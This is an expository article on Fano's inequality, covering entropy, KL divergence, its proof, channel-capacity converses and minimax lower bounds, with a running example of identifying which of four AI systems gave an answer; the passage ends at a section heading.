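# Fano's inequality and the limits of identifying a system from observations

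## Guessing which source produced the data

Fano's inequality, a theorem of information theory, gives a lower bound on the error rate of any method for guessing which of several known sources produced some data. Engineers first used it for communication, where the candidates are the messages a sender might have sent. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) lists group testing, ranking and density estimation among its later uses. A monitor that must identify which AI system it is observing faces the same problem.

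One of M candidate sources, V, produces data Y. An observer who knows exactly how each candidate behaves sees Y and names a guess V̂ ("V-hat"). The error probability P_e is the probability that V̂ differs from V. In practice, people have to estimate how the candidates behave, but a lower bound on P_e for the fully informed observer also applies to them. If a fully informed observer must err at least 30% of the time, so must a less informed one.

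All the arithmetic uses one fictitious example. Four AI systems get the same yes-or-no question. System 1 answers "yes" 90% of the time, system 2 70%, system 3 30% and system 4 10%. Someone picks one of the four with equal chances, asks the question once and passes on the answer. Averaged over the four systems, the answer is "yes" exactly half the time. This averaged distribution is called the mixture.

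### Uncertainty before and after the answer

The quantities come from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. The basic one is entropy, the average uncertainty about V before any observation:

H(V) = Σ P(v) log₂ (1/P(v)), with the sum over all candidates v.

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2 and in nats when they are natural, with one nat equal to about 1.44 bits. For M equally likely candidates the entropy is log₂ M, so the four systems start at 2 bits. Unequal chances always give less. If the chances were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy would be 1.75 bits. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, relate entropy to the game of twenty questions. In this example, asking about the candidates in order from most to least likely takes 1.75 yes-or-no questions on average. In general, the best strategy needs between H(V) and H(V) + 1 questions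 on average.

An event with only two outcomes has its own symbol, the binary entropy:

h(p) = p log₂ (1/p) + (1 − p) log₂ (1/(1 − p)).

The binary entropy h(p) is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and peaks at 1 bit for p = 1/2. A single answer from system 1 has entropy h(0.9) = 0.469 bits. Answers from systems 2 and 3 are harder to predict, with entropy h(0.7) = h(0.3) = 0.881 bits each.

Now suppose the answer is "yes". By Bayes' rule the chances of the four systems move from 25% each to 45%, 35%, 15% and 5%, and the entropy of those four numbers is 1.675 bits. A "no" gives the same figures in reverse order. Conditional entropy averages the remaining uncertainty over everything the observer might see:

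H(V|Y) = Σ P(y) H(V|Y = y).

Here both answers leave 1.675 bits, so H(V|Y) = 1.675.

Seeing data never raises uncertainty on average, but a particular observation can. If the starting chances are instead 85% for system 1 and 5% for each of the others, the entropy starts at 0.85 bits. A "no" raises it to 1.77 bits, about twice the starting value, while a "yes", which is much more common, lowers it to 0.44 bits. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.68 bits, which is below the starting value.

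Mutual information is the average reduction:

I(V;Y) = H(V) − H(V|Y).

If each system is equally likely at the start, one answer removes 2 − 1.675 = 0.325 bits of uncertainty about which system gave it, or about a sixth of the total.

### How far apart two sources are

Entropy describes one distribution at a time. To compare two, take the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ (P(y)/Q(y)).

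The ratio P(y)/Q(y) is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the observation y favours P over Q. KL divergence is the average of its logarithm when the data really do come from P, so it measures how fast data from P reveal that they are not from Q. For system 1 against system 2,

D(P₁‖P₂) = 0.9 log₂ (0.9/0.7) + 0.1 log₂ (0.1/0.3) = 0.168 bits.

KL divergence adds up over independent observations. After six independent answers from system 1, the evidence against system 2 averages about 1 bit, or odds of two to one. System 4 is much easier to rule out, because a single answer provides an average of D(P₁‖P₄) = 2.54 bits, or odds of nearly six to one.

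KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. D(P₂‖P₁) is 0.222 bits, while D(P₁‖P₂) is 0.168. The first is larger because system 2 gives "no" three times as often as system 1, and a "no" is strong evidence against system 1. If Q never produced some answer that P sometimes gives, D(P‖Q) would be infinite, since one such answer would rule out Q. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

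Mutual information turns out to be an average of KL divergences. By Bayes' rule P(v|y)/P(v) equals P(y|v)/P(y), so

I(V;Y) = average of log₂ (P(V|Y)/P(V)) = average of log₂ (P(Y|V)/P(Y)) = Σ P(v) D(P_v‖P̄),

where P̄ is the mixture of all the sources. In the running case P̄ is a fair coin. Systems 1 and 4 each diverge from it by 1 − h(0.9) = 0.531 bits, and systems 2 and 3 by 1 − h(0.7) = 0.119 bits. The average is 0.325, the same number as before.

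This second method is often more useful because it starts from how the sources behave and doesn't require the observer's updated beliefs. Scarlett and Cevher show that replacing the mixture with any other distribution Q raises the average divergence by exactly D(P̄‖Q), which is never negative. For example, measuring all four systems from system 2 gives an average of 0.451 bits, which is 0.126 bits too high. Someone who can't work out the mixture can therefore use a more convenient distribution and still get a valid upper bound on the information.

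### Adding observations, and processing them

The chain rule for entropy says that the uncertainty of a pair is the uncertainty of one member plus what remains of the other:

H(V,Y) = H(V) + H(Y|V) = H(Y) + H(V|Y).

The identity H(V) + H(Y|V) = H(Y) + H(V|Y) follows from writing the joint probability as both P(v)P(y|v) and P(y)P(v|y), then taking logarithms and averaging. In the running example, H(V) is 2 bits and H(Y|V) is the average of the four binary entropies, 0.675 bits. H(Y) is 1 bit and H(V|Y) is 1.675 bits, so both sides equal 2.675 bits.

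The version for mutual information splits up several observations. For two answers Y₁ and Y₂,

I(V;Y₁,Y₂) = I(V;Y₁) + I(V;Y₂|Y₁).

The last term is the average information that the second answer gives about V to someone who already knows the first. The rule follows from writing the left side as H(V) − H(V|Y₁,Y₂), then subtracting and adding H(V|Y₁) in the middle.

Suppose the same system answers twice, independently. The two answers together carry 0.531 bits about V. (The divergence of system 1 from the mixture is also 0.531 bits, but only because of the frequencies chosen here.) The first answer provides 0.325 bits and the second adds 0.206. The second adds less because the observer can partly predict it from the first. When the answers are independent given the system, n answers carry at most n times the information of one.

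More answers bring more information. More thinking about the same answers does not, and that is the data-processing inequality. Suppose the guess V̂ depends on V only through Y: the observer may compute anything from Y and may toss coins, but has no other line to the truth. Then

I(V;V̂) ≤ I(V;Y).

For the proof, which Polyanskiy and Wu give in this form, apply the chain rule to the pair (Y,V̂) in both orders:

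I(V;Y,V̂) = I(V;Y) + I(V;V̂|Y) = I(V;V̂) + I(V;Y|V̂).

Once Y is known, the guess V̂ gives no further information about V, so I(V;V̂|Y) = 0. The term I(V;Y|V̂) is an average of mutual informations, which are KL divergences, so it cannot be negative. Dropping these two terms from the two chain-rule expansions of I(V;Y,V̂) gives I(V;V̂) ≤ I(V;Y).

Some processing steps lose no information about the source, while others lose most of it. An observer with two answers who keeps only the number of "yes" replies still has all 0.531 bits, because the order of independent answers doesn't help identify the system. An observer who keeps only whether the two answers agreed has 0.051 bits left, because agreement doesn't distinguish a system that nearly always answers "yes" from one that nearly always answers "no".

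If the observer also sees response times or a file name, the condition on V̂ requires including them in Y. Otherwise, the inequality no longer applies to the guess the observer actually makes.

### Average error and worst-case error

An estimator is any rule, random or not, that turns observations into a guess. A loss assigns each pair of truth and guess a number that measures how bad the guess is. The natural loss for naming a source is 1 for a wrong name and 0 for a right one, while the loss for estimating a quantity might be the squared distance from the truth. The estimator's risk is its expected loss, which under the 0-or-1 loss is the probability of error.

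That risk depends on which source is the true one, so "the" error rate of an estimator is ambiguous. One way out is a prior, a set of probabilities for V before any data arrive, under which one averages. The other is to take the source on which the estimator does worst. Three rules for the running case show how far the two can part:

| Rule | Error if system 1 or 4 is the true one | Error if system 2 or 3 is the true one | Average, equal prior | Worst case |
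|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the answer and name one of the four at random | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| On "yes" name system 1, on "no" name system 4 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| On "yes" name system 1 with probability 7/16, otherwise system 2; on "no" name system 4 with probability 7/16, otherwise system 3 | 0.606 | 0.606 | 0.606 | 0.606 |

The rule that always names system 1 or system 4 has the lowest possible average error when the systems are equally likely, because it picks the most likely system after each answer. But it is always wrong when the true system is 2 or 3, since it never names them. Any rule without randomness will never name some of the systems here, because two possible answers can lead to at most two names.

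Minimax risk is the smallest worst-case expected loss that any estimator can achieve:

minimax risk = min over estimators of (max over v of the risk when V = v).

(In infinite problems the minimum and maximum become an infimum and a supremum.)

An estimator's largest risk is at least as large as any weighted average of its risks. Therefore, for every prior, the minimax risk is at least the lowest average risk that any estimator can achieve under that prior. In the running example, equal prior probabilities give a bound of 0.55, so no rule can have a worst-case error below 0.55.

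A better prior gives systems 1 and 4 a probability of 7/32 each, and systems 2 and 3 a probability of 9/32 each. Systems 1 and 2 are then tied as the most likely after a "yes", and the lowest average error rises to 0.606. The randomised rule in the table has exactly this error on every system, so 0.606 is the minimax risk. Polyanskiy and Wu prove that with finitely many sources and a loss bounded from below, the lowest average error under the hardest prior always equals the minimax risk.

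The hardest prior is often difficult to find, and proving a lower bound rarely requires it. People usually choose a prior that makes the calculation easy, most often one that gives equal probability to each of a well-chosen set of candidates, and accept that the resulting bound may be somewhat below the true worst case.

### What a lower bound adds to a test of one method

Suppose someone builds a classifier for the four systems and finds that it errs 60% of the time when the systems are equally likely. This shows that a 60% error rate is achievable, but not whether another classifier could reach 40%, and testing ten more classifiers wouldn't settle that either. A lower bound on the error rate applies to every possible classifier, including those nobody has invented. Scarlett and Cevher call such bounds "algorithm-independent impossibility results" and point out that when a method's error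 is close to the bound, there is little point in trying to improve it.

With one yes-or-no answer, we can calculate the error probability directly by naming the most likely system after each possible answer and adding up the errors, which gives 55%. For a long transcript, the same calculation is infeasible because it needs the probability of every possible transcript under every candidate. Finding an upper bound on I(V;Y) requires much less. Sometimes counting is enough, because n yes-or-no answers carry at most n bits whatever their frequencies, so reliably naming one of M sources takes roughly log₂ M answers.

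By the data-processing inequality, the bound on the data's information about V also applies to the guess V̂. In the running example, V̂ can carry at most 0.325 bits of information about V, but identifying the system with certainty takes 2 bits. No estimator can exceed this limit without more data. The limit is specific to this Y and these four candidates, and asking a second question would change it. Fano's inequality converts the shortage of bits into a lower bound on the probability of error.

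## Fano's inequality and its proof, 1952 to 1961

Robert Fano, an Italian-born electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), derived the inequality in the early 1950s while teaching a doctoral seminar on information theory. He later included it in his textbook *Transmission of information* (1961). According to the National Academies, people often call the book the bible of the field. Some lecturers call the result Fano's lemma, as in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 13*. Fano wrote an article on it for the online encyclopedia Scholarpedia in 2008.

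Engineers of the 1950s called the conditional entropy H(V|Y) the "equivocation" of a channel. One main result of Feinstein's MIT doctoral thesis, *A New Basic Theorem of Information Theory* (1954), is that with the right codes, the equivocation approaches zero as the code gets longer. Equivocation is measured in bits, but the user of a communication line wants to know how often messages come out wrong. Fano's inequality relates the equivocation to that error rate.

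For M candidates, a guess V̂ and an error probability P_e,

H(V|V̂) ≤ h(P_e) + P_e log₂(M − 1).

The left side is the average uncertainty about the true source given only the guess. The right side depends only on the error probability and the number of candidates. Merhav (2026), in *Fano's Inequality and Channel Capacity in the Individual-Sequence Regime*, abbreviates the right side to φ(P_e), which is convenient for what follows.

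With four candidates, φ is 0 bits at P_e = 0, 0.63 bits at 10%, 1.36 bits at 30% and 2 bits at 75%, the error rate of blind guessing. Past 75% it falls, reaching 1.58 bits at 100%, because someone who knows that a guess is always wrong can rule out the guessed candidate.

The lower bound on the error probability is the smallest P_e at which φ reaches the uncertainty that remains after the guess. If 1.36 bits remain, for example, the error probability is at least 30%, because φ is below 1.36 bits for every smaller P_e. The bound has no simple formula, but φ rises steadily from P_e = 0 to P_e = 1 − 1/M, so trial and error on a calculator finds it quickly.

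### The proof

Let E equal 1 when the guess is wrong and 0 when it is right. E is a yes-or-no event with probability P_e, so its entropy is h(P_e). Now take someone who knows V̂, and use the chain rule to write this person's joint uncertainty about E and V in both orders:

H(E,V|V̂) = H(V|V̂) + H(E|V,V̂)

H(E,V|V̂) = H(E|V̂) + H(V|E,V̂).

Anyone who knows both the truth and the guess can see whether they match, so H(E|V,V̂) = 0. Equating the two expansions gives

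H(V|V̂) = H(E|V̂) + H(V|E,V̂).

Up to here everything is an equality. The inequality comes from putting a ceiling on each term on the right.

Knowing the guess cannot raise the average uncertainty about whether it is wrong, so H(E|V̂) ≤ H(E) = h(P_e).

Theentropy H(V|E,V̂) is an average over the two values of E. When the guess is right, no uncertainty about V remains. When it is wrong, which happens with probability P_e, V is one of the other M − 1 candidates, so the uncertainty is at most log₂(M − 1). The average is therefore at most P_e log₂(M − 1). Adding the two upper bounds completes the proof.

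The argument can also be described as a series of questions. Someone who has the guess and wants the truth first asks whether the guess is right, and the answer gives at most h(P_e) bits of information. They need to search for the source among the M − 1 others only if the answer is "no". If the total uncertainty was large, then either the answer was hard to predict or the search was needed often, and both require errors.

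The proof does not assume that the candidates are equally likely. In the earlier case, system 1 has an 85% chance and each of the others 5%, so the entropy is 0.848 bits if no data arrive. Since φ reaches 0.848 at P_e = 0.15, the inequality puts the error probability at 15% or more, and always naming system 1 gives an error probability of exactly 15%.

### From the guess to the observations

H(V|V̂) depends on the guesser. A bound for every guesser has to use H(V|Y) instead, and the data-processing inequality supplies the step. Since the guess carries no more information about V than the observations do,

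H(V|Y) ≤ H(V|V̂) ≤ φ(P_e).

As before, the step requires that V̂ depend on V only through Y. Three variables related in this way form a Markov chain, the standard term that Venkataramanan (2015) uses in *Data Processing, Fano's Inequality, Channel Coding Converse*.

Weissman, Alkan and colleagues (2015), in *EE376A Information Theory Lecture 12*, condition on Y from the first line of the proof, which gives H(V|Y) ≤ φ(P_e) directly. This works because the guess is computed from Y, so fixing Y also fixes the guess, and a wrong guess again leaves M − 1 candidates. If the guess also depends on coin tosses, the tosses can be counted as part of Y.

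Replacing V̂ by Y can make the bound much looser. Suppose there are four equally likely systems, and a log file names the right one half the time and is blank the other half. The log then carries 1 bit of information about V on average. The best an observer can do is read the name when it is there and guess when it isn't, which gives an error rate of 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5%. But φ reaches 1 bit at P_e = 0.19, so the bound only guarantees an error rate of at least 19%. Another source of data with the same 1 bit could allow far fewer errors, and the bound has to hold for both because it depends only on the number of bits.

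### The simplified form

Most applications use a cruder version. When the M candidates are equally likely, H(V) = log₂ M, so H(V|Y) = log₂ M − I(V;Y). Replace h(P_e) by its largest value, 1 bit, and log₂(M − 1) by log₂ M:

log₂ M − I(V;Y) ≤ 1 + P_e log₂ M,

and therefore

P_e ≥ 1 − (I(V;Y) + 1)/log₂ M.

When information is measured in nats, the 1 added to it becomes ln 2. Scarlett and Cevher take the inequality to mean that the error probability can be small only if the data remove nearly all of the initial uncertainty.

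The appeal is that P_e now stands alone on one side, so anyone with an upper bound on the information can write down the floor at once. To see the price, take four equally likely candidates and an observation that shows the true label with probability 0.7 and each of the three other labels with probability 0.1. The remaining uncertainty is

H(V|Y) = 0.7 log₂(1/0.7) + 3 × 0.1 log₂(1/0.1) = 1.357 bits,

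so the observation carries 2 − 1.357 = 0.643 bits. Believing the label is the best policy, and it errs 30% of the time. The exact form gives 30% as well, because φ(0.3) = 0.881 + 0.3 × 1.585 = 1.357. Replacing h(P_e) by 1 lowers the floor to 22.5%, and replacing log₂ 3 by log₂ 4 lowers it again, to 17.8%.

Both replacements matter less as the number of candidates grows. The table sets the two forms beside the lowest error that any method can reach:

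| Case, all candidates equally likely | Information, bits | Lowest possible error | Floor from the exact form | Floor from the simplified form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 candidates, true label shown 70% of the time, each other label 10% | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| The four AI systems, one yes-or-no answer | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| 4 candidates, log names the source half the time, otherwise blank | 1.00 | 0.375 | 0.19 | 0 |
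| 1,024 candidates, log names the source half the time, otherwise blank | 5.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With 1,024 candidates, the two forms differ by less than half a percentage point. The remaining gap, between 40% and 50%, comes from the data, not the simplification.

The simplified form also gives no useful bound once the data carry at least log₂ M − 1 bits about V. This threshold is one bit for four candidates and zero for two. With two candidates, the formula becomes P_e ≥ −I(V;Y), which is true of any probability.

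The exact form still works for two candidates. The term P_e log₂(M − 1) disappears because log₂ 1 = 0: learning that a two-way guess is wrong reveals the answer. What remains is

H(V|Y) ≤ h(P_e).

*Lower Bounds for Adaptive Relaxed Locally Decodable Codes* (2026), on codes that let a reader recover one piece of a message from a few symbols, credits this version of the inequality to Fano's 1961 book. With two equally likely candidates and 0.2 bits of information, h(P_e) must be at least 0.8, so the error probability P_e is at least 0.243. An observation that shows the wrong candidate 24.3% of the time reaches this minimum. A log that records the correct candidate 20% of the time and is otherwise blank also carries 0.2 bits, but guesses based on it are wrong 40% of the time.

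For two candidates, the textbook formula can give a negative lower bound on the error probability, which is easy to mistake for proof that the data suffice. Using h(P_e) directly avoids this problem.

### When the inequality is exact

Before any simplification, the proof itself gives something away in two places. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, write out the difference. In the present notation,

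φ(P_e) − H(V|V̂) = [h(P_e) − H(E|V̂)] + P_e [log₂(M − 1) − H(V|V̂,E=1)].

They call the first bracket Jensen slack. It is zero exactly when every guess is equally reliable, so that knowing which name was guessed doesn't help predict whether the guess is wrong. They call the rest non-uniform confusion slack, which is zero when, given an error, all the other candidates are equally likely. The 0.7 and 0.1 case satisfies both conditions. Karim and colleagues show that, among all ways of observing M equally likely candidates with a given error rate, this symmetric kind carries the least information. The floor based on H(V|Y) is exact only if the guess also keeps all the information about V that Y contains.

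In the case above with one yes-or-no answer, the best rule names system 1 on "yes" and system 4 on "no". Each name is wrong 55% of the time, so there is no Jensen slack. When the rule wrongly names system 1, the true system is system 2 with probability 64%, system 3 with 27% and system 4 with 9%. The inequality allows up to φ(0.55) = 1.86 bits of remaining uncertainty. The actual figure is 1.68 bits, and this uneven confusion accounts for all of the 0.19-bit gap.

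With the half-blank log, an observer who names system 1 whenever the log is blank is always right when naming 2, 3 or 4, but wrong 60% of the time when naming 1. When that name is wrong, the other three systems are equally likely, so confusion contributes nothing and the whole 0.35-bit gap between H(V|V̂) and φ(P_e) is Jensen slack. An observer who picks a name at random when the log is blank has the same error rate and no gap, but the names no longer show which guesses to trust. That information was in Y, so its loss appears in the data-processing step.

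Karim and colleagues wanted the split because they use the inequality in reverse, to calculate a minimum amount of information from a measured error rate. Their language models read a prompt that assigns words to keys, then filler text, and must report one of the words. In one test with about 50 candidate words, a small model chose correctly 25.5% of the time. The inequality implies that its choices carried at least 0.45 nats (about 0.64 bits) of information about the right word.

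Their gloss, "high error implies low used information", overstates the result. A model that always named the word after the correct one in a fixed list of 50 would be wrong every time, yet its output would carry the full ln 50 = 3.91 nats. The inequality guarantees only 0.02 nats here. High error makes the guaranteed minimum small but doesn't cap the true amount. Low information does imply high error, as they write later in the same paper, and lower bounds on error rely on this direction.

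### What has to be defined first

The number on the right side of the inequality is meaningful only if every symbol is defined. This requires a random variable V with finitely many values and a probability for each, an estimator that produces V̂ from Y, and an error defined as V̂ ≠ V.

Research on code-writing models shows how easily one of these can be missing. *The Security Budget of Code-LLM Prompt Hardening* (Tai, 2026) studies filters that clean up a prompt before the model receives it. One of its theorems limits the sum of two quantities: the information the model's program carries about a reference solution, and the information shared between the model's outputs before and after someone tampers with the prompt. Fano's inequality seems an obvious tool here because the usual score in this field, the share of problems whose first generated program passes the tests, resembles one minus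 an error probability.

Tai declines to use Fano's inequality for that theorem. A program passes if it behaves like the reference solution on the tests, and many differently written programs do. Recovering the reference solution itself is a different event, and no one had specified an estimator for it. An appendix gives the result the inequality would yield if V were the class of all programs with the same behaviour, and notes that the experiments never construct such a variable.

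Elsewhere in the same paper, Tai applies the inequality to HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Tai sorts the worked examples in each prompt into 34 classes by the type and sign of their outputs, and a small parser estimates the class. The entropy of the classes is 2.19 nats. The parser gets the class wrong 3.0% of the time on unfiltered prompts and 3.7% on the worst kind of altered prompt. Fano's inequality limits how much uncertainty about the class remains given either version, and from these limits Tai derives that the two versions share at least 1.67 nats of information. When a filter deletes the worked examples, the parser's error rate rises to 46.3% and the guaranteed minimum drops to zero. These figures concern only the visible examples, and Tai doesn't extend them to whether the generated programs pass hidden tests.

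The error floor depends on the choice of V, even when the data stay the same. Suppose the monitor of the four AI systems only wants to know whether the system leans towards "yes" (systems 1 and 2) or "no" (systems 3 and 4). A single answer matches the lean 80% of the time, so the two-candidate form gives a floor of 20%, which the monitor reaches by guessing the lean that matches the answer. The floor for naming the individual system was 43%.

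The bound also depends on which guesses are permitted. If the observer may reply "none of these" or "I don't know", and that reply counts as an error, it rules out no candidate, so log₂(M − 1) becomes log₂ M. A language model can likewise produce a word outside the list of candidates. Karim and colleagues avoid this by taking the model's highest-scoring candidate word as its guess, regardless of what it would have printed.

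Errors in estimating I(V;Y) can also invalidate the floor. A valid floor requires the true value or an upper bound on it, and an underestimate produces a floor that is too high. Tai checked two common estimators on artificial data with a known answer. Where the true value was 1.53 nats, a nearest-neighbour estimator returned 1.31. With 16 equally likely candidates, 1.31 nats would give a simplified floor of 28%, while the true value supports only 20%. The other estimator, a neural network, returned 1.76 nats. Such an overestimate keeps the floor valid but makes it weaker.

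### No reliable messages above capacity

The inequality was first used to prove a limit on communication codes. A sender picks one of M equally likely messages, V, and encodes it as n symbols X₁, …, X_n. A noisy channel turns them into Y₁, …, Y_n, from which the receiver guesses the message. Weissman and Bıyık, in *Channel Coding Theorem*, define the rate of the code as R = (log₂ M)/n, in bits per channel use, and the capacity C as the largest value of I(X;Y) over all probability distributions of the input symbol. At rates below C, there are codes whose error probability goes to zero as n grows. The converse is that no such codes exist at rates above C.

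Assume that the channel is memoryless, meaning that the noise strikes each symbol independently. The message fixes the symbols sent, so

I(V;Yⁿ) = H(Yⁿ) − H(Yⁿ|V) ≤ Σ H(Y_i) − Σ H(Y_i|X_i) = Σ I(X_i;Y_i) ≤ nC,

where Yⁿ stands for the whole received string. The first inequality holds because the entropy of a string is at most the sum of the entropies of its symbols. However clever the code, n uses of the channel convey at most nC bits about the message.

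Fano's inequality does the rest. Putting log₂ M = nR into the simplified form gives

P_e ≥ 1 − C/R − 1/(nR).

If R exceeds C, the right side approaches the positive number 1 − C/R as n grows, so longer codes can't push the error below that limit.

Take a channel that flips each binary symbol with probability 10%. Its capacity is 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 bits per symbol. A code with rate 0.75 uses 100 symbols to send one of 2⁷⁵ messages, and its receiver must err at least 27.9% of the time. With 1,000 symbols the floor is 29.1%, and the limit is 29.2%. At a rate of 0.5, below capacity, the formula gives a negative number and so forbids nothing. (Above capacity the true error probability of the best codes in fact tends to one, which takes a sharper argument.)

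This derivation does not involve the decoder or the structure of the code. That is a large part of why Fano's inequality is, as Merhav writes, the most common tool for proving converses in channel coding.

The inequality also helps interpret Feinstein's result about equivocation. For a message of nR bits, φ(P_e) is roughly h(P_e) + P_e nR, so a code that sends 500 bits and errs on 1% of messages can leave as much as 5.1 bits of equivocation. The inequality guarantees that equivocation vanishes only if the error probability falls faster than 1/n.

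The same derivation covers codes in which the receiver reports back to the sender and stops once it is confident enough. *A Tight Second-Order Converse Bound for Variable-Length Feedback Codes* (2026) limits the average number of transmissions to N and obtains

(1 − P_e) log₂ M ≤ CN + h(P_e).

The paper then accounts exactly for the gap between a given code and this limit. The gap comes from stopping before the permitted average, from transmissions that carry less than C bits, and from final uncertainty that is lower than Fano's inequality allows for that error rate.

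All of this assumes probabilities for the messages and the noise, but Merhav's own contribution does not. It replaces conditional entropy with the length per symbol to which Lempel–Ziv, a standard compression algorithm, can shrink the sent sequence using the received one as an aid. It also replaces P_e with the fraction of wrongly decoded symbols. For a fixed pair of sequences, φ of that fraction is at least the compressed length per symbol, minus a correction that approaches zero as the sequences get longer.

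Merhav's result does not assume randomness, so it has to restrict the decoder to a machine with a fixed number of internal states that processes the received sequence block by block. Without randomness, the noise is one particular sequence, and on many channels an unrestricted decoder built for that sequence could subtract it and recover the message perfectly. The classical inequality allows any decoder because the randomness of V and of the noise already limits what can be learned about V from Y.

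## From decoding messages to minimax lower bounds, 1970s to 1990s

A channel decoder picks from a finite list of messages and is either right or wrong. Statisticians more often estimate a number, a vector or a curve, and their estimates are practically never exactly right. An estimate of a population's average height from a sample will be off by at least some fraction of a millimetre, so every method misses the exact value with probability 1. Statisticians therefore care about how far off an estimate is on average, but Fano's inequality includes no measure of distance.

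Two Soviet mathematicians, Rafael Hasminskii (whose name is transliterated in several ways) and Ildar Ibragimov, were among the first to close this gap, in the late 1970s. Much of their work concerned density estimation, which uses a sample to estimate the curve describing how likely each value is. Has'minskiĭ (1978), in *A lower bound for risks of non-parametrical estimates of density*, measured error by the largest difference between the estimated and true curves. For curves of a given smoothness, he proved that no estimator's error can shrink faster, as the sample grows, than that of estimators already known. Ibragimov and Khas'minskii (1981), in *More on the estimation of distribution densities*, instead measured error by the total area between the two curves, which can't exceed 2. They found a class of extremely smooth densities for which the worst-case error stays above 1 at every sample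 size. This is possible because even very smooth densities can spread over an arbitrarily wide range, leaving a sample of any size sparse.

Hasminskii and Ibragimov's later paper *On Density Estimation in the View of Kolmogorov's Ideas in Approximation Theory* connected such bounds with the theory of approximating functions and listed Fano's inequality among its key words. In the 1980s, Lucien Birgé worked out how the best error rate for a general class depends on how many well-separated members the class has. By 1987, the tool was standard enough for Devroye's textbook *A Course in Density Estimation* to give "Fano's lemma" its own section.

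Engineers use the term "converse" for what statisticians call a minimax lower bound, as *A strong converse bound for multiple hypothesis testing* (2017) explains. In *Lower Bounds for Estimation and Learning*, Scarlett draws other parallels between the two fields, such as between feedback from the receiver and choosing measurements adaptively. He also warns that the models simple enough to analyse may be further from reality in data problems than in communication.

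### From an estimate to a guess

We can bring distance in by choosing a finite list of candidates from the infinite set of possibilities. Let θ be the unknown parameter, Θ the set of its possible values, and ρ(θ,θ′) the distance between two values. We choose a packing, which is a set of M parameters θ₁, …, θ_M in Θ with every two at least 2δ apart. We then pick V uniformly at random from 1 to M and draw the data Y from the distribution with parameter θ_V.

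Now take any estimator θ̂ of the parameter and turn it into a guess at the index: let V̂ be the j for which θ_j is closest to θ̂. Suppose the estimate falls within δ of the truth, so that ρ(θ̂,θ_V) < δ. By the triangle inequality, the distance to any other candidate θ_j is

ρ(θ̂,θ_j) ≥ ρ(θ_V,θ_j) − ρ(θ̂,θ_V) > 2δ − δ = δ.

The true candidate is therefore the closest one, and the guess is right. Turned round, this means that whenever the guess is wrong, the estimate is off by at least δ. A quantity that is never negative and is at least δ with probability P_e averages at least δP_e, so

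average of ρ(θ̂,θ_V) ≥ δ P_e.

The left side is an average over the M candidates, and the worst case over all of Θ is at least as large as any such average. Fano's inequality bounds P_e from below, and the result is

max over θ of the expected ρ(θ̂,θ) ≥ δ P_e ≥ δ [1 − (I(V;Y) + 1)/log₂ M].

Because the right side doesn't depend on the estimator, it is a lower bound on the minimax risk. Chen and Jiang (2020) state the reduction in this form in *Minimax Lower Bounds*. For squared-distance loss, δ² replaces δ. More generally, Oechtering allows any loss Φ(ρ) that never decreases as the distance ρ grows, and Φ(δ) then replaces δ.

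The estimator can be designed without knowledge of the list, and its output doesn't have to be on the list. Knowing the list would make estimation easier, but the bound holds even then.

The four AI systems from the earlier example illustrate the method. Suppose someone wants to estimate how often an unknown system answers "yes", which could be any frequency from 0 to 1. The four systems' frequencies, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, are at least 0.2 apart, so δ = 0.1. After one answer, Fano's inequality puts the identification error at 43% or more, so the worst-case average error in the estimated frequency is at least 0.043. The best possible rule estimates 0.75 after a "yes" and 0.25 after a "no". Its worst-case average error is 0.25, almost six times the bound. Some of the gap comes from Fano's inequality, since the true identification error is 55%. Most of it comes from the reduction, which counts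 every wrong guess as an error of only 0.1 and ignores all frequencies except four.

Constants from this method are usually poor. Statisticians use it mainly to find how the error depends on the sample size and the dimension.

### Bounding the information by comparing pairs

Applying the bound requires an upper limit on I(V;Y), which is the average divergence of the candidate distributions from their mixture P̄. The mixture is often hard to work with. For example, the logarithm of a sum of a thousand bell curves doesn't simplify. Two bell curves are easy to compare, so it helps to compare pairs of candidates with each other instead of comparing each candidate with the mixture.

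The function log(1/x) is convex, which means that its value at an average is at most the average of its values. For every observation y,

log (1/P̄(y)) ≤ (1/M) Σ_k log (1/P_k(y)).

Add log P_j(y) to both sides and average over data drawn from P_j:

D(P_j‖P̄) ≤ (1/M) Σ_k D(P_j‖P_k).

Averaging over j as well gives

I(V;Y) ≤ (1/M²) Σ_j Σ_k D(P_j‖P_k) ≤ max over j,k of D(P_j‖P_k).

*Constructing Alternatives for Fano's Method* (Kandasamy, Calle-Saldarriaga and Zamir, 2024) calls the version with the mixture "global" and the version with pairs "local". The global version is always at least as tight. For the four systems, the true mutual information is 0.325 bits, while the average pairwise divergence is 0.756 bits. The largest pairwise divergence, between systems 1 and 4, is 2.54 bits, which is useless as an upper bound because V has only 2 bits of entropy. The largest divergence works well only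 when all the pairs are about equally hard to tell apart, so people who use it choose candidates with that property.

KL divergence adds up over independent samples, because the log-likelihood ratio for the whole dataset is the sum of those for the single samples:

D(P_jⁿ‖P_kⁿ) = n D(P_j‖P_k),

where Pⁿ is the distribution of the n samples together. Lafferty, Liu and Wasserman (2010), in *Minimax Theory*, rely on the same identity. If D_max is the largest pairwise divergence for one sample, in bits, then n samples carry at most nD_max bits about V, and

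minimax risk ≥ δ [1 − (n D_max + 1)/log₂ M].

This implies that an estimator whose worst-case error is below δ/2 needs more than (½ log₂ M − 1)/D_max samples.

For a fixed set of candidates, the ceiling nD_max eventually passes log₂ M and the bound becomes useless, as it must, because enough data will separate any fixed set of different sources. To get a useful bound at every n, people move the candidates closer together as n grows, keeping nD_max at a fixed fraction of log₂ M. The speed at which δ has to shrink is the error rate they want.

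### The mean of a normal distribution

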